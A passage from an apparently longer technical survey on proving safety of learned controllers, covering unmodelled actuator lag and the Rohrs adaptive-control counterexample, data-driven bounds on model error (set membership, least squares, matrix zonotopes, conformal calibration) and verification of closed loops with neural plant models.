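so a tool can treat the limit as one more layer of the network. The proof still needs the right value of c, and real actuators can differ greatly from their models. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026), the simulated servo could turn at no more than 2 rad/s, while the real one reached 10. A stronger actuator than expected may seem harmless, but it makes movements that a proof with the lower limit never considered.

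Actuators also need time to respond. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) found that the joints that tilt a drone's rotors respond much like a damped spring. Such a lag adds the joint's actual position and speed to the state, so, like delay, it changes the structure of the system.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains during operation, are the best-known case of proofs failing because of an omitted lag. According to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), theorists in the 1970s proved that these controllers eventually become optimal for linear plants with unknown parameters. The proofs assumed what the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls the ideal case, in which the designer knows the delay and an upper limit on the number of state variables, among other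 things.

In the early 1980s, Rohrs and colleagues simulated such controllers on a plant with a fast lag that the model omitted:

ẏ = −y + 2v and v̈ + 30v̇ + 229v = 229u.

The model assumed that the command takes effect at once (v = u). With u = −k·y, this gives ẏ = −(1 + 2k)·y, which is stable for every positive gain k. With the omitted lag included, the loop is stable only for k below about 17, even though the lag seems reasonable to leave out because it dies out about 15 times as fast as the plant responds.

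A fixed controller with k = 20 would fail for the same reason, but an adaptive controller can reach such a gain by itself. In a simplified version, k rises at a rate proportional to y². Under ideal conditions, y goes to zero and k settles. If a small sinusoidal disturbance affects the measurement, y never stays at zero, so k keeps rising until it passes 17 and the loop becomes unstable. Rohrs and colleagues observed this slow drift followed by sudden instability. They also caused instability with a reference signal at about 16 radians per second, where the lag reverses the sign of the plant's response and the controller adjusts its gains in the wrong direction.

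In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) judged that most earlier remedies were qualitative or held only locally, and that many needed a reference signal that keeps exciting the plant. They proved that confining the adjusted gains to a fixed range, a technique called projection, keeps all signals bounded from any starting point and for any reference, for a class of omitted dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. In the simplified version, this means capping k below 17, so the designer still has to know something about the lag to choose the cap.

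More recent theorems bound the omitted dynamics a controller can tolerate. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability as long as the effect of the omitted dynamics stays below a threshold. If the plant model is a neural network, its approximation error counts towards this effect. A larger network may have a smaller error, but it can also react more sharply to changes in its input, which lowers the threshold and leaves the loop less tolerant of the remaining error.

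## How tightly can measured data bound a model's error?

The proofs described so far assume bounds such as |w| ≤ 0.1 or a between 0.9 and 1.1, which have to come from measurements of the plant. System identification, the fitting of a model to recorded data, usually aims for the best single estimate, but a safety proof requires a set of models that contains the true one.

Control engineers have two main ways to bound a model's error from measured data. Set-membership identification assumes a hard limit on the noise and keeps every parameter value consistent with the data. Finite-sample statistics assumes random noise and bounds the error of a least-squares estimate with high probability.

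### Two measurements

When the controller in the running example is on, the vehicle obeys

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k),

where a now stands for the factor by which the whole closed loop multiplies the state. Its true value is 0.5, but the engineer does not know this. On an empty test track, the engineer records two steps, one from 1 to 0.55 and one from 2 to 0.95.

Suppose |w| ≤ 0.1. The first step then requires a to lie between 0.45 and 0.65. The second requires 2a to lie between 0.85 and 1.05, so a lies between 0.425 and 0.525. Only values from 0.45 to 0.525 fit both. The second step gives a narrower range because the vehicle started further out, where the same noise is smaller relative to the effect of a. A proof that uses the combined range guarantees that the vehicle stays within about ±0.21 (from r = 0.525r + 0.1), barely more than the ±0.2 for a known a.

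Now suppose the engineer assumes |w| ≤ 0.02. The first step requires a value between 0.53 and 0.57, and the second requires one between 0.465 and 0.485. No value fits both, so the data refute the assumption.

But if the engineer had recorded only the first step, the calculated range would have been 0.53 to 0.57. This range looks precise but excludes the true value, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. A proof based on it would conclude that the vehicle stays within 0.02/(1 − 0.57), or about ±0.047. However, a steady disturbance of 0.05, as large as the one in the first step, would take the real vehicle to 0.1.

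*Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) gives the general rule that data can refute prior assumptions but cannot confirm them. If no model fits both the data and the assumptions, that doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The noise bound may be too small, or the equation may have the wrong form.

### Set membership with more data

Researchers have studied this approach since the late 1960s under the name "unknown but bounded" errors, according to Milanese and Vicino (1991), in *Optimal Estimation theory for dynamic systems with set membership uncertainty*. For a linear plant model

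x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k),

the method keeps every pair (A, B) for which x(k+1) − A·x(k) − B·u(k) lies in W at every recorded step. Each new measurement can remove pairs but never add any. If the disturbance really stayed in W, the true pair is always in the set, even if an adversary picked the disturbances.

The bound must also cover sensor errors. If readings can be wrong by up to 0.1 and a is near 0.5, the bound in the example must rise from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25.

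A measurement narrows the set most when the noise is close to its limit. If the vehicle starts at x = 1 and the disturbance is +0.1, it moves to 0.6, and |w| ≤ 0.1 rules out every a below the true 0.5. Over T steps with uniformly distributed noise, the most extreme disturbance typically falls short of the limit by an amount proportional to 1/T. Li, Yu and colleagues proved in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (2023) that the width of the set shrinks at this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for linear systems with such noise. Doubling the data therefore roughly halves the width, whereas least squares needs four times the data to halve its error.

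Their proof requires the same noise limit for every state variable. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) relaxes this requirement, allowing any convex set as the noise limit. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (Yi, Lu and Yu, 2026) obtains the same rate for bilinear systems, whose equations also contain products of states and commands.

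### Choosing the noise bound

The fast rate depends on a tight noise bound. Li, Yu and colleagues showed that if the assumed bound is too large, the set stops shrinking at a width proportional to the excess.

An overly cautious disturbance bound can make the data useless for proving safety. In the running example, with a = 0.5 and disturbances of up to 0.1, the vehicle stays within ±0.2 during normal driving. A wrong value of a therefore changes the predicted next state by at most 0.2·|a − 0.5|, which is no more than 0.1 for any a from 0 to 1. If the engineer assumes |w| ≤ 0.2, the extra 0.1 covers this error, so all these values fit the data however long the vehicle drives. A safety proof then has to cover a = 1, where a steady disturbance pushes the vehicle out of its lane.

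The opposite error is more dangerous, and an engineer can make it by learning the bound from the data. The obvious method is to take the smallest bound that some model can satisfy. For the two measurements above, this gives a bound of 0.05 and leaves a = 0.5 as the only possible value. Both are correct only by luck, because the two disturbances were +0.05 and −0.05. If both had been +0.05, the second step would have ended at 1.05, and the method would have given a bound of 0.017 and left only a = 0.533, when the true value is 0.5.

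Li, Yu and colleagues point out that a bound learned this way never exceeds the true bound, so the set may exclude the true parameters. They add a margin, which shrinks as data accumulate, so that the set contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. Calculating the margin requires knowing how often the noise comes close to its limit, so the method replaces one assumption about the noise with another.

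Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a long enough recording will eventually violate any per-step bound. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the average squared noise over the whole recording. The set of models consistent with the data eventually becomes empty if the engineer underestimates the noise variance, and may never converge to a single model if the engineer overestimates it. Even with the right variance, the proven bound on the set's width shrinks only with the fourth root of the data length, so halving it can take 16 times the data.

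No method can distinguish a disturbance proportional to the state from a change in the parameter, as Brändle and colleagues also note. If the road slopes away from the centre so that w = 0.1x, a vehicle with a = 0.5 moves exactly like one with a = 0.6 and no disturbance. Set membership keeps both values of a as possibilities if the noise bound is large enough to include the slope's effect. Least squares estimates a as 0.6, and its usual error bounds don't apply because the disturbance depends on the state.

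### The least-squares bound

Least squares picks the A and B that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. Older theory described its accuracy only as the amount of data goes to infinity. More recent theorems hold for a finite recording. For stable linear systems with Gaussian noise and random inputs, the bound in the survey *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* by Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) amounts to the following, with probability at least 1 − δ:

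error ≤ C·√( d·log(d/δ) / (T·s) ).

- The error is the most by which the estimated A and B can mispredict the next state, for a combined state and command vector of length 1.
- T is the number of recorded steps. It must exceed a minimum, the burn-in time, before the bound applies.
- d is the number of state variables plus the number of commands.
- δ is the probability that the recording is misleading.
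- s is the signal-to-noise ratio: the variance of the state and command in the direction in which they vary least, divided by the largest noise variance.
- C is a fixed number that does not depend on the system.

If the recording was misleading, every later run relies on a wrong model.

We cannot use the formula directly to get a range for a proof, because s depends on the unknown system. Tsiamis and colleagues also warn that the constants are large. They give a second bound that uses the recorded states instead of s and requires knowing only the noise variance. The general theorem is from *Learning Without Mixing* by Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018). The table applies the bounds to the running example with a = 0.5, Gaussian noise and 95% confidence. We calculated all the figures from the published formulas.

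| Bound on the error in a | Half-width after T steps | Steps needed for ±0.05 | Time at 10 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem (approximate, no guarantee) | 1.7/√T | 1,150 | 2 minutes |
| Bound from the recorded states | 2.6/√T | 2,800 | 5 minutes |
| General theorem | 2,200/√T | 2 billion | 6 years |

The general theorem covers systems of any size and is useful because it shows what makes a system hard to learn. Simchowitz and colleagues also give sharper constants for systems with one state variable. For a proof, an engineer would use the bound computed from the recorded states, which needs only about two and a half times as much data as the approximation without a guarantee.

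The conservative constants also make the two traditions harder to compare. In Li, Yu and colleagues' simulations of a Boeing 747, set membership gave smaller sets than 90% least-squares confidence regions, but some of that advantage may come from loose constants in those regions.

### Why normal operation teaches little

The noise variance cancels out in the table because, without added inputs, the noise is also what moves the vehicle. Larger disturbances blur each measurement, but they also push the vehicle further from the centre, where *a* has more effect.

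For the same reason, Simchowitz and colleagues found that less stable systems are easier to learn. The central limit theorem gives a standard error of √((1 − a²)/T). A loop with a = 0.5 needs about 38 times as much data as one with a = 0.99 for the same accuracy, because it brings the vehicle back to the centre before the disturbances can add up. A controller that works well therefore produces less informative data. (This doesn't extend to every unstable system. With several state variables, least squares can fail to converge at all, as Brändle and colleagues note.)

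Normal operation can also leave some parameters completely undetermined. Suppose that the effect of the command is unknown too, so that

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k), with u(k) = −0.5·x(k).

Here a again describes the plant alone. The recorded data depend only on a − 0.5b. Under the old controller, a plant with a = 1 and b = 1 behaves exactly like one with a = 1.5 and b = 2, since both multiply the state by 0.5, so no amount of data from that controller can distinguish them. If the engineer changes the controller to u = −1.5x, the first plant multiplies the state by −0.5 and stays stable, but the second multiplies it by −1.5 and becomes unstable.

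Persistent excitation requires a window length m and a number α > 0 such that, over any m consecutive steps, the state and command vary by a mean square of at least α² in every direction. Data collected with u = −0.5x violates this condition because the points (x, u) all lie on one line, so the variation perpendicular to that line is zero.

The usual remedy is to add a small random signal to the command. In the example, a signal of up to 0.05 widens the vehicle's reachable interval from ±0.2 to ±0.3 if b = 1. If both the signal and the disturbance are uniformly distributed, least squares estimates b to within about 0.1 after 1,500 steps. Engineers can also choose inputs with enough distinct frequencies, as *Accurate Parameter Estimation for Risk-aware Autonomous Systems* (2020) does.

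Random inputs do not always help identify a nonlinear system. In *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied systems made of known nonlinear terms with unknown coefficients, such as a pendulum of unknown mass and length. They proved that random inputs suffice if the system stays bounded, the noise is not purely discrete and each term is real-analytic (equal to a convergent power series near any point), as polynomials and sines are. The error then shrinks as 1/√T with least squares, and as 1/T with set membership if the noise bound is tight. Their simulations of a pendulum and a drone matched both rates.

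They also give a counterexample:

x(k+1) = a·f(x(k) − 4) + b·u(k) + w(k),

where f(s) is zero for s ≤ 0 and e^(−1/s²) for s > 0. If the inputs stay within ±2 and the disturbances within ±1, a system that starts at 0 never gets beyond 3. The term with a acts only above 4, so the data contain no information about it. A mechanical end stop or a cable that goes taut would have a similar effect on a real machine.

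In their simulation of this system, the set-membership range for *a* never shrank, so the method at least showed that *a* was unknown. It could show this only because the model included the term with *a*. A model without that term would have fitted all the data perfectly.

Real-analytic terms can be almost as hard to learn in practice. If a pendulum swings by at most 0.1 radians, the sine of its angle differs from the angle itself by less than 0.0002, which ordinary noise easily hides. The theorem guarantees that the data will eventually suffice, but Musavi and colleagues leave formulas for its constants to future work.

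### When the true system is outside the model class

All these guarantees assume that some choice of parameters makes the model exactly right, apart from the noise. As data accumulate, an estimate normally converges to the parameters with the smallest prediction error. *From PAC bounds on the generalization error to PAC bounds* (2026) distinguishes these from the true parameters, and the two are the same only if the model class contains the plant.

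If none of the candidate models matches the plant, the model selected depends on how the engineer collected the data. Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli (2026) studied this case for a finite list of linear models in *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set*. Suppose one candidate is wrong by 0.1 about the effect of the state and another is wrong by 0.1 about the effect of the command. If the command varied more than the state during the experiment, the first candidate fits better, and otherwise the second does. The probability of missing the best-fitting candidate falls exponentially with the amount of data, so a long recording can give great confidence in a model that is wrong for the conditions in which it is later used.

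Engineers often use a linear model for a nonlinear plant. *Learning Linearized Models from Nonlinear Systems under Initialization Constraints with Finite Data* (Xin, She and colleagues, 2025) bounds the model's error when the engineer can restart the plant N times at a chosen distance q from its resting point and record one step each time. The bound has one term for noise, proportional to 1/(q√N), and one for nonlinearity, proportional to q. Running more experiments reduces only the noise term. Starting closer to the resting point reduces the nonlinearity term but increases the noise term. With the best choice of q, the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(-1/4).

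Suppose a plant moves from x to 0.5x + 0.1x³ at each step. Experiments at x = ±2 give a slope of 0.9, those at ±1 give 0.6 and those at ±0.5 give 0.525, and repeating them does not change these values. The slope at the resting point is 0.5, but a safety proof needs more than this exact value. At x = 2, a linear model with slope 0.5 predicts 1.0, while the plant moves to 1.8, so the proof's disturbance bound has to include the gap of 0.8.

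Set membership can reveal this kind of error only if the data cover the right states. With an assumed disturbance bound of 0.1 and no actual disturbance, a step from x = 1 allows slopes from 0.5 to 0.7, and a step from x = 2 allows slopes from 0.85 to 0.95. These ranges don't overlap, so the two steps together refute the linear model. Data from x = 1 alone would leave it unrefuted, and the resulting model would predict that a vehicle at x = 2 moves to 1.5 at most.

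An engineer who doesn't trust any particular equation can instead assume a limit on how steeply the plant's response changes with the state, as *Control of nonlinear systems* does. (Gaussian process models, covered in a later section, make a different smoothness assumption.) For this plant, the steepest slope between −2 and 2 is 1.7. From this limit and an exact measurement at x = 1, the engineer can conclude that a vehicle at x = 2 moves to between −1.1 and 2.3. The range contains the true value of 1.8 but also extends beyond the lane edge, so the engineer needs measurements closer to x = 2. If the engineer had assumed a limit of 1, the range would have been −0.4 to 1.6, which excludes the true value, and the measurement at x = 1 could not have shown that the limit was wrong.

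## Can reachable sets be computed directly from measured trajectories?

The methods in the preceding section use data to find a range for each parameter, which a reachability tool can then use. Matrix zonotopes combine these two steps. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for linear plants with unknown A and B, and *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) extended it. Like set membership, the method assumes a known disturbance bound and keeps every model that fits the data. It then propagates the initial set through all of those models at once.

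### From data to a set of models

The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the recorded states in a matrix X₋, the commands in U₋ and the states that followed them in X₊, with one column per recorded step.
2. Form M_w, the set of all matrices whose columns lie within the disturbance bound W. The actual disturbances are somewhere in this set.
3. Compute the set of models M = (X₊ − M_w)·[X₋; U₋]†, where † stands for the pseudoinverse, which also gives the least-squares estimate.
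4. Starting from the initial set, compute R(k+1) = M·(R(k) × U) + W at each step, where U is the set of allowed commands.

M is a matrix zonotope, a centre matrix plus a linear combination of fixed matrices with bounded coefficients. If W is centred on zero, the centre of M is the least-squares estimate of A and B.

The method requires the rows of [X₋; U₋] to be linearly independent, which means a rank of n + m for n state variables and m commands. An engineer can check this directly. As in the preceding section, data recorded only under u = −0.5x are not enough.

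The sets contain every reachable state because M contains the true model. The true plant satisfies [A B]·[X₋; U₋] = X₊ − W₋, where W₋ holds the actual disturbances. Multiplying both sides on the right by the pseudoinverse of [X₋; U₋] shows that [A B] is in M. If R(k) contains every state the plant can be in at step k, applying the true model to any of those states and adding any allowed disturbance gives a state in R(k+1). By induction, the same holds at every later step.

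For the two measurements in the preceding section, from 1 to 0.55 and from 2 to 0.95, X₋ is (1, 2) and its pseudoinverse has entries 0.2 and 0.4. There is no U₋ because a stands for the whole closed loop. The centre of the range for a is 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.49. With |w| ≤ 0.1, the disturbances can shift this value by up to 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.06, so a lies between 0.43 and 0.55. This is wider than the exact range of 0.45 to 0.525.

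### Tightening the set

M is too large because it includes models that cannot fit the data. To get a = 0.55, both disturbances must be −0.1. But then the first measurement gives a = 0.65 and the second gives a = 0.525, so no single value of a fits both.

In the later paper, Alanwar and colleagues introduced the constrained matrix zonotope, which allows only combinations of disturbances that are consistent with some model. In the example, this means w₂ = 2w₁ − 0.15. Since both disturbances are at most 0.1 in size, w₁ must lie between 0.025 and 0.1, so the range of a = 0.55 − w₁ is exactly 0.45 to 0.525.

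Prior knowledge adds further constraints. An engineer may know that two state variables do not affect each other, or that an entry of A lies in a certain range. The method accepts any knowledge that can be written as |Q·[A B] − Y| ≤ R, where the inequality holds for each entry. On a simulated plant with five state variables, the plain method took 0.008 seconds, the constrained one 12 seconds and the one with prior knowledge 20 seconds. Each produced smaller reachable sets than the one before.

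More data also does little to improve the plain method. With one state variable, the half-width of M is 0.1·Σ|x|/Σx², summed over the recorded steps. If every step starts at |x| = 1, the half-width is 0.1 regardless of the number of measurements. The pseudoinverse averages the measurements, but the bound has to cover the case where every disturbance pushes the average in the same direction.

An engineer can recover some of this loss with little extra computation. The 2020 proof works for any matrix H with [X₋; U₋]·H = I, not just the pseudoinverse. In the example, one choice of H uses only the first measurement and gives 0.45 to 0.65, while another uses only the second and gives 0.425 to 0.525. The true value is in both ranges, so it must be in their overlap, 0.45 to 0.525, which is again the exact range. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi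 and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea during operation, computing a new set of models from each batch of data and intersecting it with the previous set.

### Tests in simulation and on a car

Alanwar and colleagues compared their method with N4SID, a standard identification algorithm, using 30 recorded steps from the simulated plant with five state variables. The reachable sets from the N4SID model, which allowed two standard deviations for model uncertainty, were much larger than those from the plain matrix zonotope. Thirty steps is not much data for such a plant, so the result may differ with longer recordings.

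The linear method's sets did not contain the true reachable sets of a simulated chemical reactor, because the reactor is nonlinear and the theorem covers only linear plants. For polynomial plants, the team adds products such as x₁² to the data matrix and uses the same formula. Another version covers other nonlinear plants if the engineer can put an upper bound on how steeply their response changes, an assumption discussed in the next section.

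The team tested this last version on a real car, a small research vehicle tracked by motion capture. They used data from other drives, with steering angle and velocity as the commands, and assumed disturbances of up to 0.05 in each position coordinate. The sets contained the car's true trajectory, but each covered only one step ahead, so the experiment doesn't show how they would grow over a longer prediction.

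Sensor noise is harder to include. If both the old and the new states contain measurement errors, their combined effect depends on A, which is unknown. The team either assumes a bound on this effect or estimates one from the data. The estimated bound gave the smallest sets in simulation, but it comes with a guarantee only if the data include the most extreme errors.

### Calibrating on whole trajectories

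Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, avoid the disturbance bound altogether. Their method, CDDR, works as follows:

1. Fit A and B by least squares to one group of trajectories.
2. For each trajectory in a second, held-out group, start the model at the recorded initial state, apply the recorded commands and compare the predictions with the recorded states.
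3. Divide each error by its standard deviation in the first group, for that step and state variable. The largest result along the trajectory is its score.
4. Choose one of the highest held-out scores as the threshold q.
5. Push the initial set and the allowed commands through the fitted model, and enlarge each resulting set by q standard deviations in every direction.

A new trajectory with a score of at most q stays inside the enlarged sets at every step. Each trajectory has only one score, so the number of trajectories required does not increase with their length. At least 59 trajectories are needed for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, as in the test without a plant model.

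Ordinary conformal prediction would use a lower threshold. With 100 held-out trajectories and a 95% target, it takes the fifth-highest score. This gives at least 95% coverage on average over many possible held-out groups, but an engineer has only one. The threshold from that group covers less than 95% of all trajectories if at most four of the 100 belong to the highest-scoring 5%. The expected number is five, and the probability of four or fewer is 43.6%.

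CDDR instead uses the second-highest score as its threshold, which is too low only if at most one of the 100 trajectories belongs to the worst 5%. This has a 3.7% probability. When Huang and colleagues repeated the calibration 1,000 times, the ordinary threshold was too low in 44.2% of them and CDDR's in 3.7%. CDDR's final sets had 27% more volume than those from the ordinary threshold, but the difference was only 3% with 5,000 held-out trajectories.

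The camera error bounds by Waite and colleagues have the ordinary guarantee. With their 1,500 runs, the true coverage is below 95% almost half the time, though usually by less than a percentage point.

Huang and colleagues also compared CDDR with plain matrix zonotopes on the plant with five state variables, giving the matrix zonotopes the true disturbance bound. When a single random number disturbed all five variables equally, as in the original 2021 test, the matrix-zonotope sets were 2.6 times as large. When each variable had its own disturbance, they were 47 million times as large by volume, or about 34 times as wide per variable. Increasing the data from 30 to 200 trajectories reduced their volume by only 16%. The comparison slightly favours CDDR, whose sets need to contain only 95% of trajectories. Still, a correct bound that is 34 times too wide would make most safety proofs fail.

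### When the controller changes

The CDDR guarantee holds for new trajectories from the same distribution as the held-out ones. That distribution depends on the controller used during recording, which is often not the one the engineer wants to verify.

For a linear plant, the prediction error has two parts. One is the accumulated effect of the disturbances, which doesn't depend on the controller. The other comes from errors in the fitted A and B, and it grows with the states and commands that the controller produces.

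Suppose the vehicle obeys x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), but the fitted model underestimates the effect of the command by 10%. If the engineer records data with random commands between −0.1 and 0.1, the errors partly cancel, and the prediction is typically off by about 0.02 after ten steps. If a controller holds the command at 0.1, the prediction is off by 0.1 after the same ten steps. A threshold calibrated on the random commands could easily be too low for this controller.

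A method that calibrates the positions of the states instead of the prediction errors is even more sensitive to a change of controller. Suppose the model is exact but there are small disturbances. Commands of up to 0.1 can take the vehicle anywhere within ±1 of the centre in ten steps, but random commands usually leave it within 0.2. In the recorded data, the vehicle therefore almost never leaves the ±1 range, and the calibration adds almost no margin. If the new controller holds the command at 0.1, the vehicle ends up at the edge of that range, and disturbances push it outside about half the time.

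Huang and colleagues tested this on the plant with five state variables. They recorded data with random commands, then changed the initial states, the controller or both. The table shows the percentage of new trajectories that stayed inside the sets at every step, against a target of 95%.

| New trajectories | CDDR | States calibrated, with a model | States calibrated, no model |
|---|---|---|---|
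| Same as in calibration | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Start at corners of the initial set | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Feedback controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Start at a corner, constant extreme command | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

CDDR kept its coverage, partly because its sets had about six times the volume of the others. Its fitted model was also accurate, since the plant was linear and the training data included 500 steps. The experiment does not show what happens when the model is poor.

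If the effect of the model error never exceeds ρ standard deviations, enlarging the sets by q + 2ρ instead of q extends the guarantee to every controller whose commands stay in U. Huang and colleagues leave calculating ρ from data to future work. The finite-sample bounds in the preceding section could supply ρ, but the guarantee would then depend on the noise assumptions behind those bounds.

For nonlinear plants, CDDR fits a separate linear model with an offset at each time step, near the states that the recorded trajectories reached. The guarantee still holds for the original distribution, but a new controller may take the plant to states where none of these models is accurate. The paper's nonlinear test did not cover this case because its plant had no commands.

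### What other variants guarantee

Several other methods from 2026 produce smaller reachable sets or compute them faster. Like matrix zonotope methods, most give a guarantee that holds with certainty and need a disturbance bound.

The product of M and R(k) is generally not a zonotope, so representing it as one loses precision. Zhang and colleagues use a richer type of set that represents the product exactly and can also describe curved or indented shapes. Only these set operations are exact, and the result still includes the effect of every model that fits the data. In one polynomial example, the calculation took 2 seconds, compared with 0.004 seconds for the 2021 method.

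*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory* (Xie, Fawzy and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constrained matrix zonotope with a slightly larger one that has no constraints and far fewer fixed matrices. In the two-measurement example, the allowed disturbances form a line segment. The method represents this segment exactly, so it also gives a range of 0.45 to 0.525 for *a*.

*Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Zhang, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) computes sets at widely spaced times and fills in the gaps in parallel. The paper also explains that the result depends on the step size because the calculation allows a different model from M at each step, so ten small steps allow more combinations than one large step. Treating a fixed parameter as one that changes causes the same overestimate. The interpolated sets are certain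 to contain the true ones. A transformer network can predict the interpolated sets to save more time, but the predicted sets have only a conformal coverage guarantee.

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) predicts reachable sets without a plant model. It trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on recorded states. A state belongs to the predicted set if the network's error on it is below a calibrated threshold. The method handled a simulated chemical reaction with 8,192 state variables, far more than the other methods could.

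Its guarantee is weaker than CDDR's because it covers each time step separately, much as the error bounds in the taxiing study covered single images rather than whole runs. The guarantee also holds only for the recorded distribution of starting states and inputs. Because a network defines the set, proving that it contains no unsafe state is itself a difficult verification problem.

### Putting a neural network in the loop

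The matrix-zonotope methods and CDDR let the commands take any value in a set U, regardless of the state. The resulting reachable sets are valid for any controller whose commands stay in U, including a neural network, but they don't account for the controller's corrections.

In the first section, the same omission tripled the width of the running example's set in a single step.

A tool can include the network by replacing R(k) × U with a set of pairs (x, u) that contains every pair the network can produce. The containment proof for matrix zonotopes still holds, because it requires only that the set include every pair that occurs. A network verifier can supply such a set, for instance through the linear bounds that α,β-CROWN computes.

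CDDR calculates with the predicted state, but the network responds to the real one. CDDR therefore also has to bound the network's commands over all states within q standard deviations of the prediction, treating the difference between the two as if it were a sensor error.

The closest test used the feedback controller in the table above, a linear rule with a limit on its commands. Huang and colleagues used it only to generate new trajectories, and their sets still allowed every command in U. An engineer could avoid the change in distribution by recording new trajectories with the finished network. But the network would then have to control the real vehicle before anyone had verified it, and the same would be true after every retraining.

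## What does a proof establish when the plant model is a neural network?

Most of the methods in the preceding section fit linear or polynomial models to data. For plants with more complicated behaviour, engineers can train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and command. If the controller is also a network, the closed loop becomes

x(k+1) = f̂(x(k), π(x(k))),

where f̂ is the learned plant model. A verifier can analyse this combination like any other network, but the resulting proof is about f̂. It applies to the plant only if somebody bounds the difference between f̂ and the plant over the whole region that the proof covers.

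### Two networks in one calculation

In the running example with a = 1, a plant network could compute s = x + u and return ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), which equals s. Connecting it to the two-neuron controller from the first section gives a network with two hidden layers that computes 0.5x. Li and colleagues treat the whole closed loop as a single computation, so the same software bounds both the controller and the plant. When the plant model consists of ordinary equations, a tool usually needs a second method. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for instance, uses one kind of bound for the equations of motion and another for the neural controller.

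Errors in the bounds now pass through two networks at every step, and they tend to be larger for wider sets. Suppose the real loop halves the set's width at each step, but bounding each network adds 30% of the current width. The computed set then grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1 per step, so the proof eventually fails even though the loop is stable.

A tool can avoid some of this growth by treating several steps as one deep network, which preserves the connection between early and late states. But deeper networks also have looser bounds and need more memory to analyse. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, therefore analyse a few steps together, enclose the result in a box and start again from that box. They also train the controller to keep the computed sets away from unsafe states. This allowed them to verify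 a lane-keeping controller for 80 steps, while controllers from five other training methods could be verified for at most 8. For a drone with 12 state variables, they could verify only 15 steps, although they sampled ten million starting states and found no unsafe run within 500 steps.

In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) show how much a network's depth can affect the safety guarantee. They trained networks of different depths to imitate the same simulated pendulum with its controller, then computed a lower bound on the probability that the pendulum stays within its limits. They got this bound by dividing the state space into regions and bounding the network separately in each.

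| Hidden layers | Regions | Proven probability of safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 99.5% | 26 s |
| 2 | 480 | 91.9% | 29 s |
| 3 | 480 | 78.8% | 31 s |
| 5 | 480 | 12.4% | 26 s |
| 5 | 1,920 | 49.2% | 6 min |

Much of this decline comes from looser bounds rather than a less safe pendulum, since using smaller regions raised the figure for the same five-layer network from 12.4% to 49.2%.

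### Neural ordinary differential equations

A neural ordinary differential equation is a network that predicts the state's rate of change instead of the next state:

ẋ = f̂(x, u).

Such a model also describes the plant between the controller's ticks. To verify it, a tool has to enclose all solutions of the equation, which it can do by guessing a range and checking the guess. Suppose a vehicle starts within ±1 of the lane's centre, and the tool guesses that it stays within ±1.1 for the next 0.1 seconds. The tool then shows that the network's predicted velocity is at most 0.8 for every state in that range. The vehicle can therefore move at most 0.08 in that time, which confirms the guess. If the predicted velocity could reach 1.5, the tool would have to try a larger range or a shorter time.

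*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses a more precise version of this check. It describes the solutions by a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that covers the remaining error. At each tick, the tool bounds the neural controller's command, holds it constant and follows the plant in small time steps until the next tick.

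Continuous time makes long predictions harder. In tests on a simulated quadrotor, Shen and Chou measured the ratio of the volumes of their computed sets to those of sets estimated from random samples. For a discrete-time neural plant model, the ratio rose from 1.3 to 1.9 when they made the horizon five times as long. For a neural controller in continuous time, it rose from 1.9 to 18.6, excluding the 42% of cases in which the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

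Shen and Chou also train the networks to be easier to verify by penalising large reachable sets. The resulting models predicted almost as accurately as ordinary ones and had much smaller sets. But this penalty favours models in which deviations die out quickly, whether or not they do so in the plant. Suppose the state starts within ±1 and the real loop multiplies it by 0.5, but the learned model multiplies it by 0.45. The computed set after one step is ±0.45, while the real state can be at 0.5. The smaller set is therefore useful only with a bound on the model's error.

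### Proofs about the learned model

Most work on neural plant models leaves out a bound on the model's error. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and suggest using conformal prediction to add an error bound.

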